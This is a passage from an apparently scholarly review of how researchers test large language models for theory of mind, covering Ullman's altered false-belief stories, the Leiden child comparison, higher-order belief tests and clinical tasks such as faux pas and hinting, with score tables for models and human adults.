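| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate (87%) |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | box | chest (94%) |
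| Cat | The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around | box | basket (97%) |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | box | basket (97%) |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket (99%) |

(In the story with transparent containers, a glass chest replaces the basket.)

The model was less consistent when Ullman changed the unfinished sentence. For the transparent bag, he also tried "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", and davinci-003 correctly favoured popcorn, at 58%. An earlier version of his paper had reported that the model got this prompt wrong too, but Ullman found that an extra space in the original prompt had made it answer "chocolate". When he asked where Mark would *look* for the cat instead of where Mark thought it was, the probability of "basket" fell from 99% to 54%.

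Some of the alterations are less clear than others. If Sam cannot read or see into the bag, the story gives her no way to know what it contains, yet the model still has to complete the sentence with an answer. In the phone-call story, John learns of the plan to move the cat, but the text still ends with the statement that "he doesn't know what happened in the room". A wrong answer to the question about Mark is the hardest to excuse, because the question adds no glass or phone call and Mark put the cat in the box himself. Ullman suggested that a model relying on the usual pattern of Sally-Anne stories, in which people look where the object is not, would make this mistake.

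### Whether a few failures outweigh many successes

Ullman used an analogy with arithmetic to argue against averaging the eight failures with the dozens of successes. Suppose a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Reporting 99% success would be a mistake. The failure suggests that the machine has memorised answers, since a general method of multiplying would have handled the larger numbers too.

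Kosinski replied that Ullman had chosen two of the forty tasks and written examples that the model failed. He argued that a few failures do not show that the model always fails, or how often it does. He also wrote that no study can prove the absence of an ability, and that a failure can have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, disadvantaged children once failed an intelligence-test item because it required knowing what a regatta was. Similarly, a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it does not understand transparency.

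The swan comparison does not really answer Ullman's argument. He was asking what method could produce both the right answers and the wrong ones, rather than estimating how often the model fails, and for that purpose a few well-chosen failures can be more useful than a large sample. The regatta comparison is a better objection. In the multiplication example, a failure on 213 × 261 is plainly a failure to multiply, but a failure on the transparent bag could have several causes. Ullman himself allowed that putting the cat *on* the basket might test a model's grasp of scenes or spatial relations as much as its theory of mind.

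Kosinski also credited critics with helping him improve the test, and his informed-protagonist control closely resembles Ullman's story of the trusted friend. GPT-4 answered the example correctly almost every time. But he did not add transparent containers to the test, and GPT-4 did badly on those.

### Where the transparent container goes wrong

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the regatta objection using fourteen stories about a mislabelled transparent container. In one, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam". The model has to say which of the two she loves eating. Pi and colleagues then added phrases that spelled out, one at a time, the inferences a reader has to make. They ran each story twenty times per model.

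| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparent" container | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" container | 19% | 20% |
| Transparent container that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

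Both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the basic version, so they favoured the answer on the label. Explaining what "transparent" means did not help, which counts against Kosinski's specific suggestion, though he had made it about an older model. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. Saying that she recognised the label hardly helped, so neither the extra length nor the word "recognises" accounts for the gain.

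Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but lacks the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such gaps to a model's picture of the world rather than to its theory of mind. That division seems too neat, because working out what a person knows from what she can see is a large part of what false-belief tasks are supposed to test. A story that says Anna recognises the ice cream already gives the model most of that inference. The experiment identifies GPT-4's error quite precisely, but it does not show that the error is unrelated to understanding minds.

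### People and the altered stories

Ullman had assumed that his changes "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM", but he did not test the altered stories on people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) did, in a side experiment to the larger set of clinical tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. According to the *Peer Review Information* (2024) published with the paper, a reviewer had complained that their new false-belief stories all followed the usual plot. The reviewer offered a story in which Beth only *thinks* about taking Anna's concert tickets out of her purse while Anna is away, then moves them in front of Anna. GPT-4 still predicted that Anna would look in the old pocket. The researchers responded by testing Ullman's four changes to the transfer story on both models and people.

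They wrote three stories, about a cat, a carton of orange juice and some biscuits, each in a standard version and four altered ones. Each of 757 adults read one story, and each model answered each story fifteen times in separate chats. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the containers were transparent, when the object was *on* something instead of in it, and when the character who moved the object had told the other character beforehand. People also failed the first two alterations but passed the third. In the two they failed, they tended to say that the character would look where he or she had left the object, even when it was in plain view somewhere else.

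The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* notes that in the two alterations people struggled with, the character can learn the truth only after coming back into the room, whereas in the others the character already knows it before returning. The wording may partly explain the difficulty, since "When John comes back home, where will he look for the cat?" can be taken to mean where he will look first, before he has seen anything. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models were following a familiar script or overlooking the physical details.

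Either way, an error on the transparent or "on the box" version of the transfer story cannot by itself show that a model lacks theory of mind, because people who certainly have it make the same error. But people and GPT-4 still respond differently to the advance warning. The experiment also covered only the transfer stories, so it does not show that people make the models' mistakes about the transparent bag.

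### What a pass would mean

Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests psychologists accept for children, either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. In their 2023 report on an early GPT-4, Bubeck and colleagues used tests inspired by the classic tasks and concluded that the model had "a very advanced theory of mind", according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 20% that a later version of GPT-4 scored on tasks with transparent containers.

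Ullman thought the dilemma left out a third possibility, that a psychologist can trust the tests with children and still doubt a machine that passes them. People judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not a recording set off by a motion detector. Children hear far less language than a model reads, and their minds work differently, so a model's pass need not be judged the same way as a child's. Ullman thought this would still be true when models passed his altered stories too.

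Kosinski's reply starts from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. Kosinski accepts that the man understands nothing, but compares him to a single neuron rather than a whole network. He argues that if one replaced every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room that did the same job, the result should still count as understanding Chinese. Theory of mind must then appear somewhere between one such neuron and the full replica, and Kosinski leaves it to the reader to decide whether current models have reached that point. The argument makes it hard to rule out theory of mind in a network on principle, but it is no evidence that a network that passes false-belief tasks has it.

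In 2025 Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, argued that much of the dispute confuses whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Most of the positive claims, including Kosinski's and Bubeck's, concern the answers, while most of the negative ones use altered stories to argue about the computation, so both sides can be right. Hu and colleagues also accept that altering a story can add new demands to the task, as Kosinski had argued against Ullman two years earlier.

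### Newer models

Ullman chose not to turn his alterations into a benchmark, because a later model could train on it, and passing would then not show what the model had understood. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for publishing even eight examples. Repeating his test on a recent model therefore requires new stories.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* tested models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1, on a new story for each of Ullman's principles. The researchers graded the models' explanations as well as their answers. These models handled altered stories and reworded prompts more reliably than models that answer at once. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. The paper's ToMi results are a reason for caution, because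 o3-mini did badly on true-belief stories, and Ullman's altered versions are in effect stories of that kind.

A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked OpenAI models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. Adults who know where an object really is tend to let that knowledge influence their predictions, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the true location, however much reasoning the researchers allowed it. GPT-4o was erratic and sometimes chose whichever container now stood where the correct one had been, as if the character remembered a spot in the room rather than a particular box.

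*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes frontier models' performance on theory-of-mind tests as brittle under simple changes. That was clearly true of GPT-4 in 2023. The direct evidence on Ullman-style changes suggests it is not true of the reasoning models of 2025, though that evidence comes from only a handful of stories.

*Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a July 2025 letter to *PNAS* by Pang, Pang and colleagues, suggested using transparent containers to test whether developers had trained newer models specifically on false-belief tasks. They reasoned that a model trained this way would attribute false beliefs to characters in any story with the familiar structure. A weakness of this test is that Strachan's adults made the same error on the transfer story without such training. Pang and colleagues' other proposal, to use tasks whose whole pattern differs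 from anything in the published literature, does not have this weakness.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also study it directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which simple classifiers could use the models' activity to identify both what the character believed and what the reader knew. Shifting the activity in the directions the classifiers had found changed the models' answers, including on tasks the classifiers had not been trained on, so the models were apparently using this information.

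Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether such activity is specific to beliefs. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, they found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same signal appears in the false-photograph task, where the representation is an out-of-date photograph rather than a belief. They leave open whether the model also has belief-specific computations. A mechanism like this might explain some of Ullman's results, because the "chocolate" label on a bag of popcorn is wrong even when Sam can see through the bag.

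## The Leiden study: eleven models and children aged 7 to 10

Kosinski and Ullman both used false-belief stories, and Kosinski took his scores for children from other researchers' experiments. Van Duijn and colleagues at Leiden University gave a wider range of tests to both models and schoolchildren in the late spring of 2023. Four of their eleven models were base models: Falcon-7B, LLaMA-30B, BLOOM and the original GPT-3 davinci. The other seven were instruction-tuned: Falcon-7B-instruct, Flan-T5, davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, PaLM 2-chat and GPT-4. The children, 37 aged seven or eight and 36 aged nine or ten, came from one Dutch and one international school.

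### The three tests

The models took the Sally-Anne test, the Strange Stories and the Imposing Memory test. The younger children took the first two, and the older children took the third.

The first-order part of the Sally-Anne test was the usual story, in which Sally leaves a ball in her box. The second-order part retold the ice-cream truck story with Sally and Anne in place of John and Mary. The truck moves from a fountain to the swings, and Sally does not know that Anne has heard about the move. The question is where Sally thinks Anne went to buy ice cream, and the right answer is the fountain. A second question, "Why?", followed each answer.

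The Strange Stories, which Francesca Happé published in 1994, test whether someone understands why people say things that are not literally true. In order of increasing difficulty, the seven stories involve a lie, pretend play, a practical joke, a white lie, a misunderstanding, sarcasm and a double bluff. In the white-lie story, a girl who wants a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books instead, but says she is really happy with her present. The test-taker has to say whether this is true and why she says it. A good explanation is that she doesn't want to hurt her parents' feelings.

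The Imposing Memory test, which dates from 1998, measures how many nested mental states a person can follow. The Leiden researchers adapted an unpublished version for children. In one of its two stories, Sam is new in town and asks his classmate Helen where to buy stamps. She sends him to the wrong place, and he wonders whether she was playing a prank or was confused herself. One true-or-false statement is that Helen thought Sam did not believe she knew where the shop was. Ten of the questions test nested mental states like this. Another twelve are only about facts in the story but combine a similar number of details, so they show whether wrong answers to the first ten might be due to poor memory.

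On the first two tests, a correct short answer earned one point. Two expert raters agreed on a score for the explanation: two points if it fully accounted for what the character did or said, one if it was partly right, and none if it was wrong, irrelevant or missing. The total was divided by three to give a score between 0 and 1, so a correct answer without a usable explanation scored 0.33. The Imposing Memory test gave one point per question and required no explanations.

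The instruction-tuned models got almost the same wording as the children. For the Sally-Anne test, the researchers put each model's own answer into the next prompt before asking "Why?" The base models got unfinished sentences to complete. Their answers went off topic so often that the researchers gave them the *correct* answer before asking them to explain it, an advantage that neither the children nor the other models had.

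### Rewriting the stories

The study gave the models three versions of each Sally-Anne and Strange Stories item. The first was the published story, which was probably in the training data, so a model might pass by remembering it. The second kept the plot but changed details such as names and objects, to detect models that depended on the exact wording. The third was a new scene that kept only the underlying phenomenon, such as irony or a second-order false belief. A model that passed the first two but failed the third had probably relied on a familiar plot. The Imposing Memory test needed no rewriting because nobody had published this version.

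The Leiden stories always kept the false belief, whereas Ullman's changes removed the reason for it. The study had no true-belief controls to catch a model that treated every absent character as mistaken. Asking "Why?" helps somewhat, but a model trained on many discussions of the Sally-Anne test may also have learned the standard explanation.

### Results by test

On the first-order Sally-Anne stories, three of the four base models and four of the seven instruction-tuned ones scored above the children's average. On the second-order stories, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still scored clearly above it, and both fell well below it on the completely new second-order story. Van Duijn's group took this to suggest that success on such tasks does not extend far beyond a few standard situations.

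The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because there was only one second-order story at each level of rewriting. The children averaged 0.225 on the second-order test, and every model except Falcon-7B scored below them on this story. A model would score 0.33 just for naming the right place, so GPT-4 must have got the location wrong. But Falcon-7B, one of the two smallest models, did badly on most of the other stories, so its lead over GPT-4 on a single story is a poor guide to which model reasons better about beliefs.

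Davinci-003 did badly on the Sally-Anne stories throughout, although it had done well in Kosinski's preprint. The Leiden researchers suspected the format was responsible, since Kosinski had given it sentences to complete, whereas they had asked it open questions.

Rewriting the Strange Stories made little difference to the scores of the five larger instruction-tuned models, and GPT-4 was close to perfect throughout. Only the two small instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and Falcon-7B-instruct, did much worse on the new versions. This result is more reliable than the one for second-order beliefs because it draws on seven kinds of story. The researchers tentatively suggested that books and online forums are full of jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings, whereas Sally-Anne stories require reasoning about how people behave in a physical situation, which models rarely encounter in training.

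The Imposing Memory test was the hardest for the models. All the base models and nearly all the instruction-tuned ones scored below the children. The exception, GPT-4, scored above them from the third level of nesting onwards, or from the second according to van Dijk's (2025) dissertation, *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, which reprints the study. The children's own accuracy on mental-state questions dropped by about 22 percentage points between the first and second levels and then stayed low, while their memory scores were mostly above 85%. Oddly, Flan-T5 improved as the questions became more deeply nested, but the test had only ten mental-state questions spread over several levels, so this could easily be chance.

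### What "above child level" means

The children averaged 0.45 on the first-order story of the Sally-Anne test and 0.225 on the second-order one. These scores are surprisingly low for seven- and eight-year-olds, who have usually begun to pass both kinds of task.

Van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and they had to explain their answers, which the original test does not require. A child who typed "box" and left the explanation blank scored 0.33 but would have passed a standard experiment.

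Given the scoring rule, the averages give only a range for how many children would have passed in the usual sense. If only children with the right answer earned points for their explanations, an average of 0.45 means that between 45% and 100% of the children knew where Sally would look. For the second-order story, the range is 22.5% to 67.5%.

This makes it easier for a model to count as "above child level". On the second-order story, a model that answered "the fountain" followed by nonsense would beat the average child. On the first-order story, it would need only a partly correct explanation. Typing and spelling are auxiliary demands that take considerable effort for a seven-year-old but none for a language model.

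The Imposing Memory test gives a fairer comparison. The older children only had to press "yes" or "no". They could listen to the stories as well as read them, look at drawings and go back to check details. Nearly all the models did worse than the children on this test. The researchers suggested that the long prompts may have been a particular problem for the base models, so the comparison may have been biased against them.

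### The same tests in 2025

Later models have passed the new second-order story that GPT-4 failed. In a bachelor's thesis from the same university, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, De Haan (2025) repeated the tests on GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Apart from one mistake by Grok-3-mini, the models answered and explained every Sally-Anne story correctly, including the rewritten ones. Claude also got every Imposing Memory question right when it reasoned before answering. However, the Leiden group put its materials online in 2023, so the stories written to avoid contamination may since have entered training data.

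The few remaining errors on the Strange Stories were mostly reasonable readings. In one story, a bag of flour bursts while a boy is cleaning the kitchen, and his father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini both raised the possibility of sarcasm but answered that the father had not yet noticed the mess.

The models still did badly on new stories based on Ullman's alterations when the container was transparent or when the object lay *on* something instead of in it. GPT-5 got partial credit for the transparent container, and every other model failed both stories completely. De Haan suggested that these stories require picturing the scene. They are also the two alterations that Strachan's adults found hard.

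### Adults and sixth-order beliefs

Robin Dunbar, one of the creators of the Imposing Memory test, later worked with researchers at Google on a similar test for models and adults. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with twenty true-or-false statements, for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. Ten statements are about mental states and ten about facts, with equal numbers of true and false ones. The statements range from second to sixth order, but the researchers counted the test-taker's own thought as the first. Their second order is therefore what most psychologists call a first-order belief, and their sixth order involves five nested mental states.

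The human baseline came from 29,259 adults in the United Kingdom. Each read one story and judged one statement, and some could still see the story while answering. For the models, the researchers added up the probabilities of "true" and "false" separately across various capitalisations, and counted the word with the larger total as the answer. They used two prompts, each with "true" and "false" in both possible sequences. With fourteen statements at each theory-of-mind order, this gave 56 answers per order.

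| Order | Adults | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 54% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 55% | 52% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% | 59% | 57% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% | 61% | 59% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% | 57% | 41% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% | 59% | 52% |

A fifth model, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything.

The best-known result is GPT-4's score of 93% at the sixth order, compared with 82% for adults, but Street and colleagues found that this difference was not significant. The scores correspond to 52 and 46 correct answers out of 56, and because each statement appears four times, the gap amounts to only one or two statements. GPT-4 and adults differed significantly only at the fifth order, where adults did better.

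The adult column also does not show how often a typical adult was right. To get one answer per statement, as they had for the models, the researchers took the majority answer from about 52 people in each condition. If each person independently had a 60% chance of judging a statement correctly, the majority would be right about nine times in ten. Matching the majority answer, as GPT-4 did, may therefore be harder than matching an individual, but the figures don't show how many individuals could follow a sixth-order statement.

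Another strange result is that adults did better at the fifth order than at the fourth. Street and colleagues speculated that a new mental process might start working at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 might have picked up the pattern from human writing. Each order had only fourteen statements, so a few awkward ones at the fourth order could explain the result more simply, but the researchers looked for such problems and found none.

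The abstract of the journal version of *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) no longer credits the best models with "a generalised capacity for ToM", and the researchers now warn that success at judging statements may not carry over to conversation. They still report that GPT-4 outperforms adults on sixth-order tasks. They also published the test items, which they had withheld in 2024 to prevent contamination.

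### Right answers from part of the chain

A person can judge a deeply nested statement correctly without following all of it. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, examined a nine-level statement, taken from an earlier test, about Frank, who has left a shopping list at home. They shortened it at every possible point from either end. Fourteen of the sixteen shorter statements were false, and so was the full one. Someone who lost track after two or three steps would usually still judge the full statement correctly. More than half the questions in two earlier studies had the same weakness.

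The researchers then wrote stories in which stopping early usually leads to a different answer. In one, a boy's drawing moves around the house and garden, and each member of the family knows about different moves. Participants had to work out a five-level belief about where the drawing was and choose from seven answers, so guessing would succeed 14% of the time. They got 80% right on the older stories but only 17% on the new ones. In a second experiment, other participants got 15% right, or 45% if they were offered a £10 bonus, encouraged to take their time, and given easier questions leading up to the hard one.

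Wilson's group did not examine the Leiden or Google items, but both sets use true-or-false statements in the Imposing Memory style. Five levels in Wilson's count correspond to Google's sixth order, where the majority of adults were right on 82% of statements. Most of them probably did not follow the whole chain, so GPT-4's score of 93% may also overstate how many levels it can follow.

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) are more optimistic about people in *Does reading words help you to read minds?* They repeated an earlier experiment with 117 students, who scored above chance at up to seven levels, even when they saw only one possible answer at a time, but the questions came from one of the two studies that Wilson's group had criticised. An older GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, did about as well as the students up to four levels (86% against 87%), then fell to around chance. It still scored above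 80% on seven-level chains of non-mental facts, such as who owns what, so chain length alone does not explain its difficulty.

### Instruction tuning and cooperation

No base model reached the children's level on average across the Leiden tests, and only larger instruction-tuned models came close to it or surpassed it. Van Duijn and colleagues found this puzzling, because models seem to acquire most of their abilities in the initial training on text. They compared instruction tuning to child development. Children are rewarded for cooperating in conversation and risk being left out if they don't, and cooperating requires attention to what the other person knows and wants. Instruction tuning similarly rewards responses that people find helpful. Both kinds of reward might strengthen the ability to take someone else's perspective.

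A more ordinary possibility is that tuning teaches a model to answer the question it is asked. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to compare models that differ only in their tuning. The Leiden study has one clear pair, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-instruct, and the tuned version failed every second-order question. Both models are small, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

PaLM and Flan-PaLM, from the Google study, are a more useful pair. They have the same size and initial training, but Flan-PaLM also has instruction tuning. It scored 84% on mental states, against PaLM's 59%. The gain on factual statements was at least as large, from 60% to 94%, so much of the mental-state gain had nothing to do with understanding minds. PaLM also answered "true" far more often when that word came first in the question (73% against 47%), which suggests that it struggled with the format.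 Flan-PaLM's tuning did not include the human feedback on responses that the Leiden analogy relies on.

Jones and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that tuning can help with mental states in particular. The original davinci scored 65% on their mental-state questions, while text-davinci-002, which is the same size but instruction-tuned, scored 73%. Both models scored near the maximum on the non-mental questions. The researchers compared the probabilities of two story continuations, so the models did not have to follow instructions or write an answer. But OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what the tuning data contained, so the improvement could come from cooperative dialogue or from better text. The Leiden group returned to its hypothesis in 2026 with a much larger set of open models.

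## Clinical tests of hints, irony and faux pas, given to models and adults

The Strange Stories are one of several tests that psychologists wrote to study people who have trouble working out what others think or mean. In another, the hinting task, a character makes an indirect remark, and the test-taker has to explain what the character means and wants someone to do. For example, a visitor who says the room is hot may want someone to open a window. Clinicians usually give this task to autistic people or people with schizophrenia. In the faux pas test, a character says something hurtful or embarrassing without realising it. Researchers wrote this test in 1998 for adults with frontal lobe damage, and a children's version for studying autism followed in 1999.

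### Why a test that separates people may not separate models

A clinical test is useful if one group of people scores even slightly lower on it than another. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, cite average faux pas scores, from groups of 59 people, of 95% for neurotypical adults (people without autism or a similar condition) and 89% for adults with mild autistic traits. A six-point gap between averages is weak evidence about any one person, and a language model is more like one person than a group. Running the same model many times doesn't make it more like a group, because every answer comes from the same system.

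Psychologists also know roughly why people fail these tests. They can usually assume that an adult who misses a hint has understood the words and is trying to answer. A model may fail or pass for reasons that would be unusual in a person. Hu and colleagues illustrate passing for an unusual reason with the mirror test, which a child or an animal passes by reaching for its own forehead after seeing a red dot there in a mirror. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detected a red dot would pass without recognising itself.

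### ChatGPT and the hinting task

Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023), in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, first gave the hinting task to the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, which did poorly under both the original and revised scoring rules. To find out why, they tested one version of the task with extra cues that the character was trying to communicate something, and another that asked directly about the character's intentions. Only the direct question improved the scores.

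The first version of *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023) concluded that ChatGPT could answer questions about intentions but did not regularly refer to them unless asked. This is a limitation for a chatbot, because people who drop hints do not normally go on to ask what the hints meant.

They later added GPT-4, which did better. According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, it scored about 67%, compared with 69% for people with schizophrenia in an earlier study and about 80% for neurotypical adults. The similar scores of GPT-4 and the people with schizophrenia do not mean that they had the same difficulty.

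ChatGPT also did well on the Strange Stories, but Brunet-Gouet and colleagues could not rule out that it already knew them.

### Outdated photographs as a control

The same experiment paired false beliefs with false photographs, which three-year-olds also find hard. If Sally photographs her marble in the basket before Anne moves it, the photograph and Sally's belief both become outdated, but only the belief involves a mind. A test-taker who can answer questions about photographs but not beliefs seems to have trouble specifically with reasoning about minds, while one who fails both may have trouble with outdated information in general.

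ChatGPT showed no such difference. It could track how a scene changed and describe a character's mistaken expectations about it. The GPT-4 version also solved first- and second-order false-belief stories, but it failed when the answer depended on a physical property, such as whether an object was visible. Equal scores on beliefs and photographs are compatible with a single mechanism for both, and Sahin and colleagues later found some evidence of one in a different model.

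Brain-imaging researchers use a similar comparison to find regions that respond more strongly to stories about beliefs than to stories about old pictures or maps. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) took sixteen stories of each kind from this research. In one belief story, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister borrows them and later leaves them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes the shoes are under the dress. In one control story, an architect receives a photocopy of a floor plan, and someone then adds a missing kitchen door to the original. The question is whether the photocopy shows the door.

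Adults found the two sets about equally hard, with 87% correct on beliefs and 86% on the controls, but the models did not. Their control scores rose with each newer model, while among the three older models the newest did worst on beliefs. Moghaddam and Honey suspected that this difference arose because the control stories required less inference, rather than from a specific difficulty with minds. They wrote eight further stories that involved inference but no false beliefs. In one, a dog eats the cookie dough while its owner is out buying sugar, and the question is whether she can finish baking. The three older models ranked in the same order on these as on the belief stories, and GPT-4 got all eight right. Stories that are equally hard for people are therefore not necessarily equally hard for models, which makes the photograph control less useful for models than it is in brain imaging.

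### What worked examples changed

Moghaddam and Honey mainly wanted to see how much the prompt affects the score. They added the instruction "Let's think step by step", two worked examples with their reasoning written out, or both. Each model answered every belief question twenty times under each condition.

| Model | Question alone | With examples and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | about 68% | no improvement |
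| davinci-003 | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 100% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instruction alone added 6 percentage points and the examples alone added 25. A review by Sarıtaş and colleagues describes a similar pattern in later work, where worked examples generally help but step-by-step instructions alone have inconsistent effects and sometimes lower scores.

The gains are narrower than the table suggests. GPT-4 averaged only 16% on four of the sixteen stories, so it must have answered the other twelve correctly almost every time to score 79% overall. Davinci-003 got six stories wrong in all twenty runs and, judging by its total, nearly always got the other ten right. Each model's 320 answers therefore amount to little more than sixteen independent results. The published margins of error reflect differences between runs, not between stories, so they make the scores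 look more precise than they are.

One of the six stories that davinci-003 always failed is very close to Wimmer and Perner's original, with the chocolate moved from a cupboard to a fridge. The model did badly on such stories in the Leiden study too, where it also had to answer questions instead of completing sentences.

In both worked examples, a character doesn't know about a change because they were absent when it happened. A model could have copied that reasoning, but it would have failed on stories where the character can see the change on arriving. Moghaddam and Honey also tried worked examples about photographs and everyday events, such as someone taking a roommate's lunch by mistake. These raised scores on the belief stories too, though the researchers tested them only on the four stories GPT-4 had failed and the six davinci-003 had failed. The examples seem to have prompted the models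 to reason step by step in general, rather than taught them anything specific about beliefs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% for a different reason, as most of its errors were replies that the story did not contain enough information. Moghaddam and Honey marked a reply as correct if it said that what Sarah assumed was unclear but depended on whether her sister had told her about the shoes. They marked it as wrong if it said only that the answer was unclear.

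### Five tests, three models and 250 adults

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 five tests in April 2023. After a reviewer pointed out that nobody could repeat an experiment on closed models that kept changing, they added LLaMA2-70B, whose weights are public. Each model took each test fifteen times, each time in a separate chat that included all the test's items.

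The human baseline came from 250 adults, about fifty per test, who typed answers to the same items. They were native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia. The study had no clinical group, so it shows how the models compare with healthy adults but not whether the models' mistakes resemble those of patients.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
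| False belief | near perfect, like adults | near perfect, like adults | near perfect, like adults |
| Hinting | above adults | similar to adults | below adults |
| Irony | above adults | below adults | below adults |
| Strange Stories | above adults | similar to adults | below adults |
| Faux pas | below adults | far below adults | above adults |

GPT-4's lead over adults was clear on the Strange Stories but only just statistically significant on hints and irony. In the irony test, the test-taker reads a short story and says whether a character meant a remark sincerely. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some ironic ones, mostly early in the chat. Seeing earlier items apparently helped it, as it might help a person. LLaMA2 made mistakes on both kinds of remark.

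All the tests except irony had already appeared in print, so the researchers wrote eighteen new items, three to six per test, with the same logic as the originals but different content. The new items were no harder for the models, except that GPT-3.5 did even worse on the new faux pas stories. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain most of the good results. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that this check is weaker for false beliefs and faux pas, because the stories in those tests all have much the same structure, which a model could learn instead of the answers.

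GPT-4 scored close to 100% on the hinting task in the study by Strachan's group, but 67% in Brunet-Gouet's study a few months later. More lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the gap, since Strachan's group allowed only one attempt and gave no credit for partly correct answers. The two groups also used different instructions, and the cause of the gap remains unclear.

### The faux pas that GPT-4 would not confirm

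In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test-taker says whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was, answers a question about the story's events, and then says whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Strachan and colleagues scored only the last answer, which should always be "no". According to Holl-Etten, GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time and people about 90%.

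The two GPT models correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, and sometimes explained why. But they usually answered the last question by saying that the story did not specify whether Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

The models' reply is literally true, because the story never mentions what Lisa knows. A reader has to infer it, since a friend would hardly insult curtains she knew were new. In the *Peer Review Information* published with the paper, one reviewer shared ChatGPT's doubts about another story, in which a guest, Uncle Tom, insults an apple pie. Tom might have thought his hosts already knew he disliked apple pie. Only 78% of the adults gave the expected answer to that story, compared with 92% for the curtains story.

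Strachan's group considered three hypotheses. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might generate several explanations but be unable to rank them, which the researchers called the Buridan's ass hypothesis, after the donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay. Or they might identify the most likely explanation but be too cautious to commit to it, the hyperconservatism hypothesis.

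To distinguish these explanations, they changed the last question to ask whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases. These results favour hyperconservatism, because a model that could not make the inference, or could not rank the possibilities, should not have improved so much.

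The test was still flawed because the expected answer never varied. A model that always answered "didn't know" would get a perfect score without reading the story. Another reviewer had raised a similar concern about the first question, on whether someone said something they shouldn't have. When the reviewer asked GPT-4 that question fifteen times without a story, it nearly always answered "yes".

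### One story with three endings

Strachan and colleagues responded by writing six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, Michael was an awkward, friendless boy who wrote poetry at school but has since become much more confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't there. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether Michael still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is.

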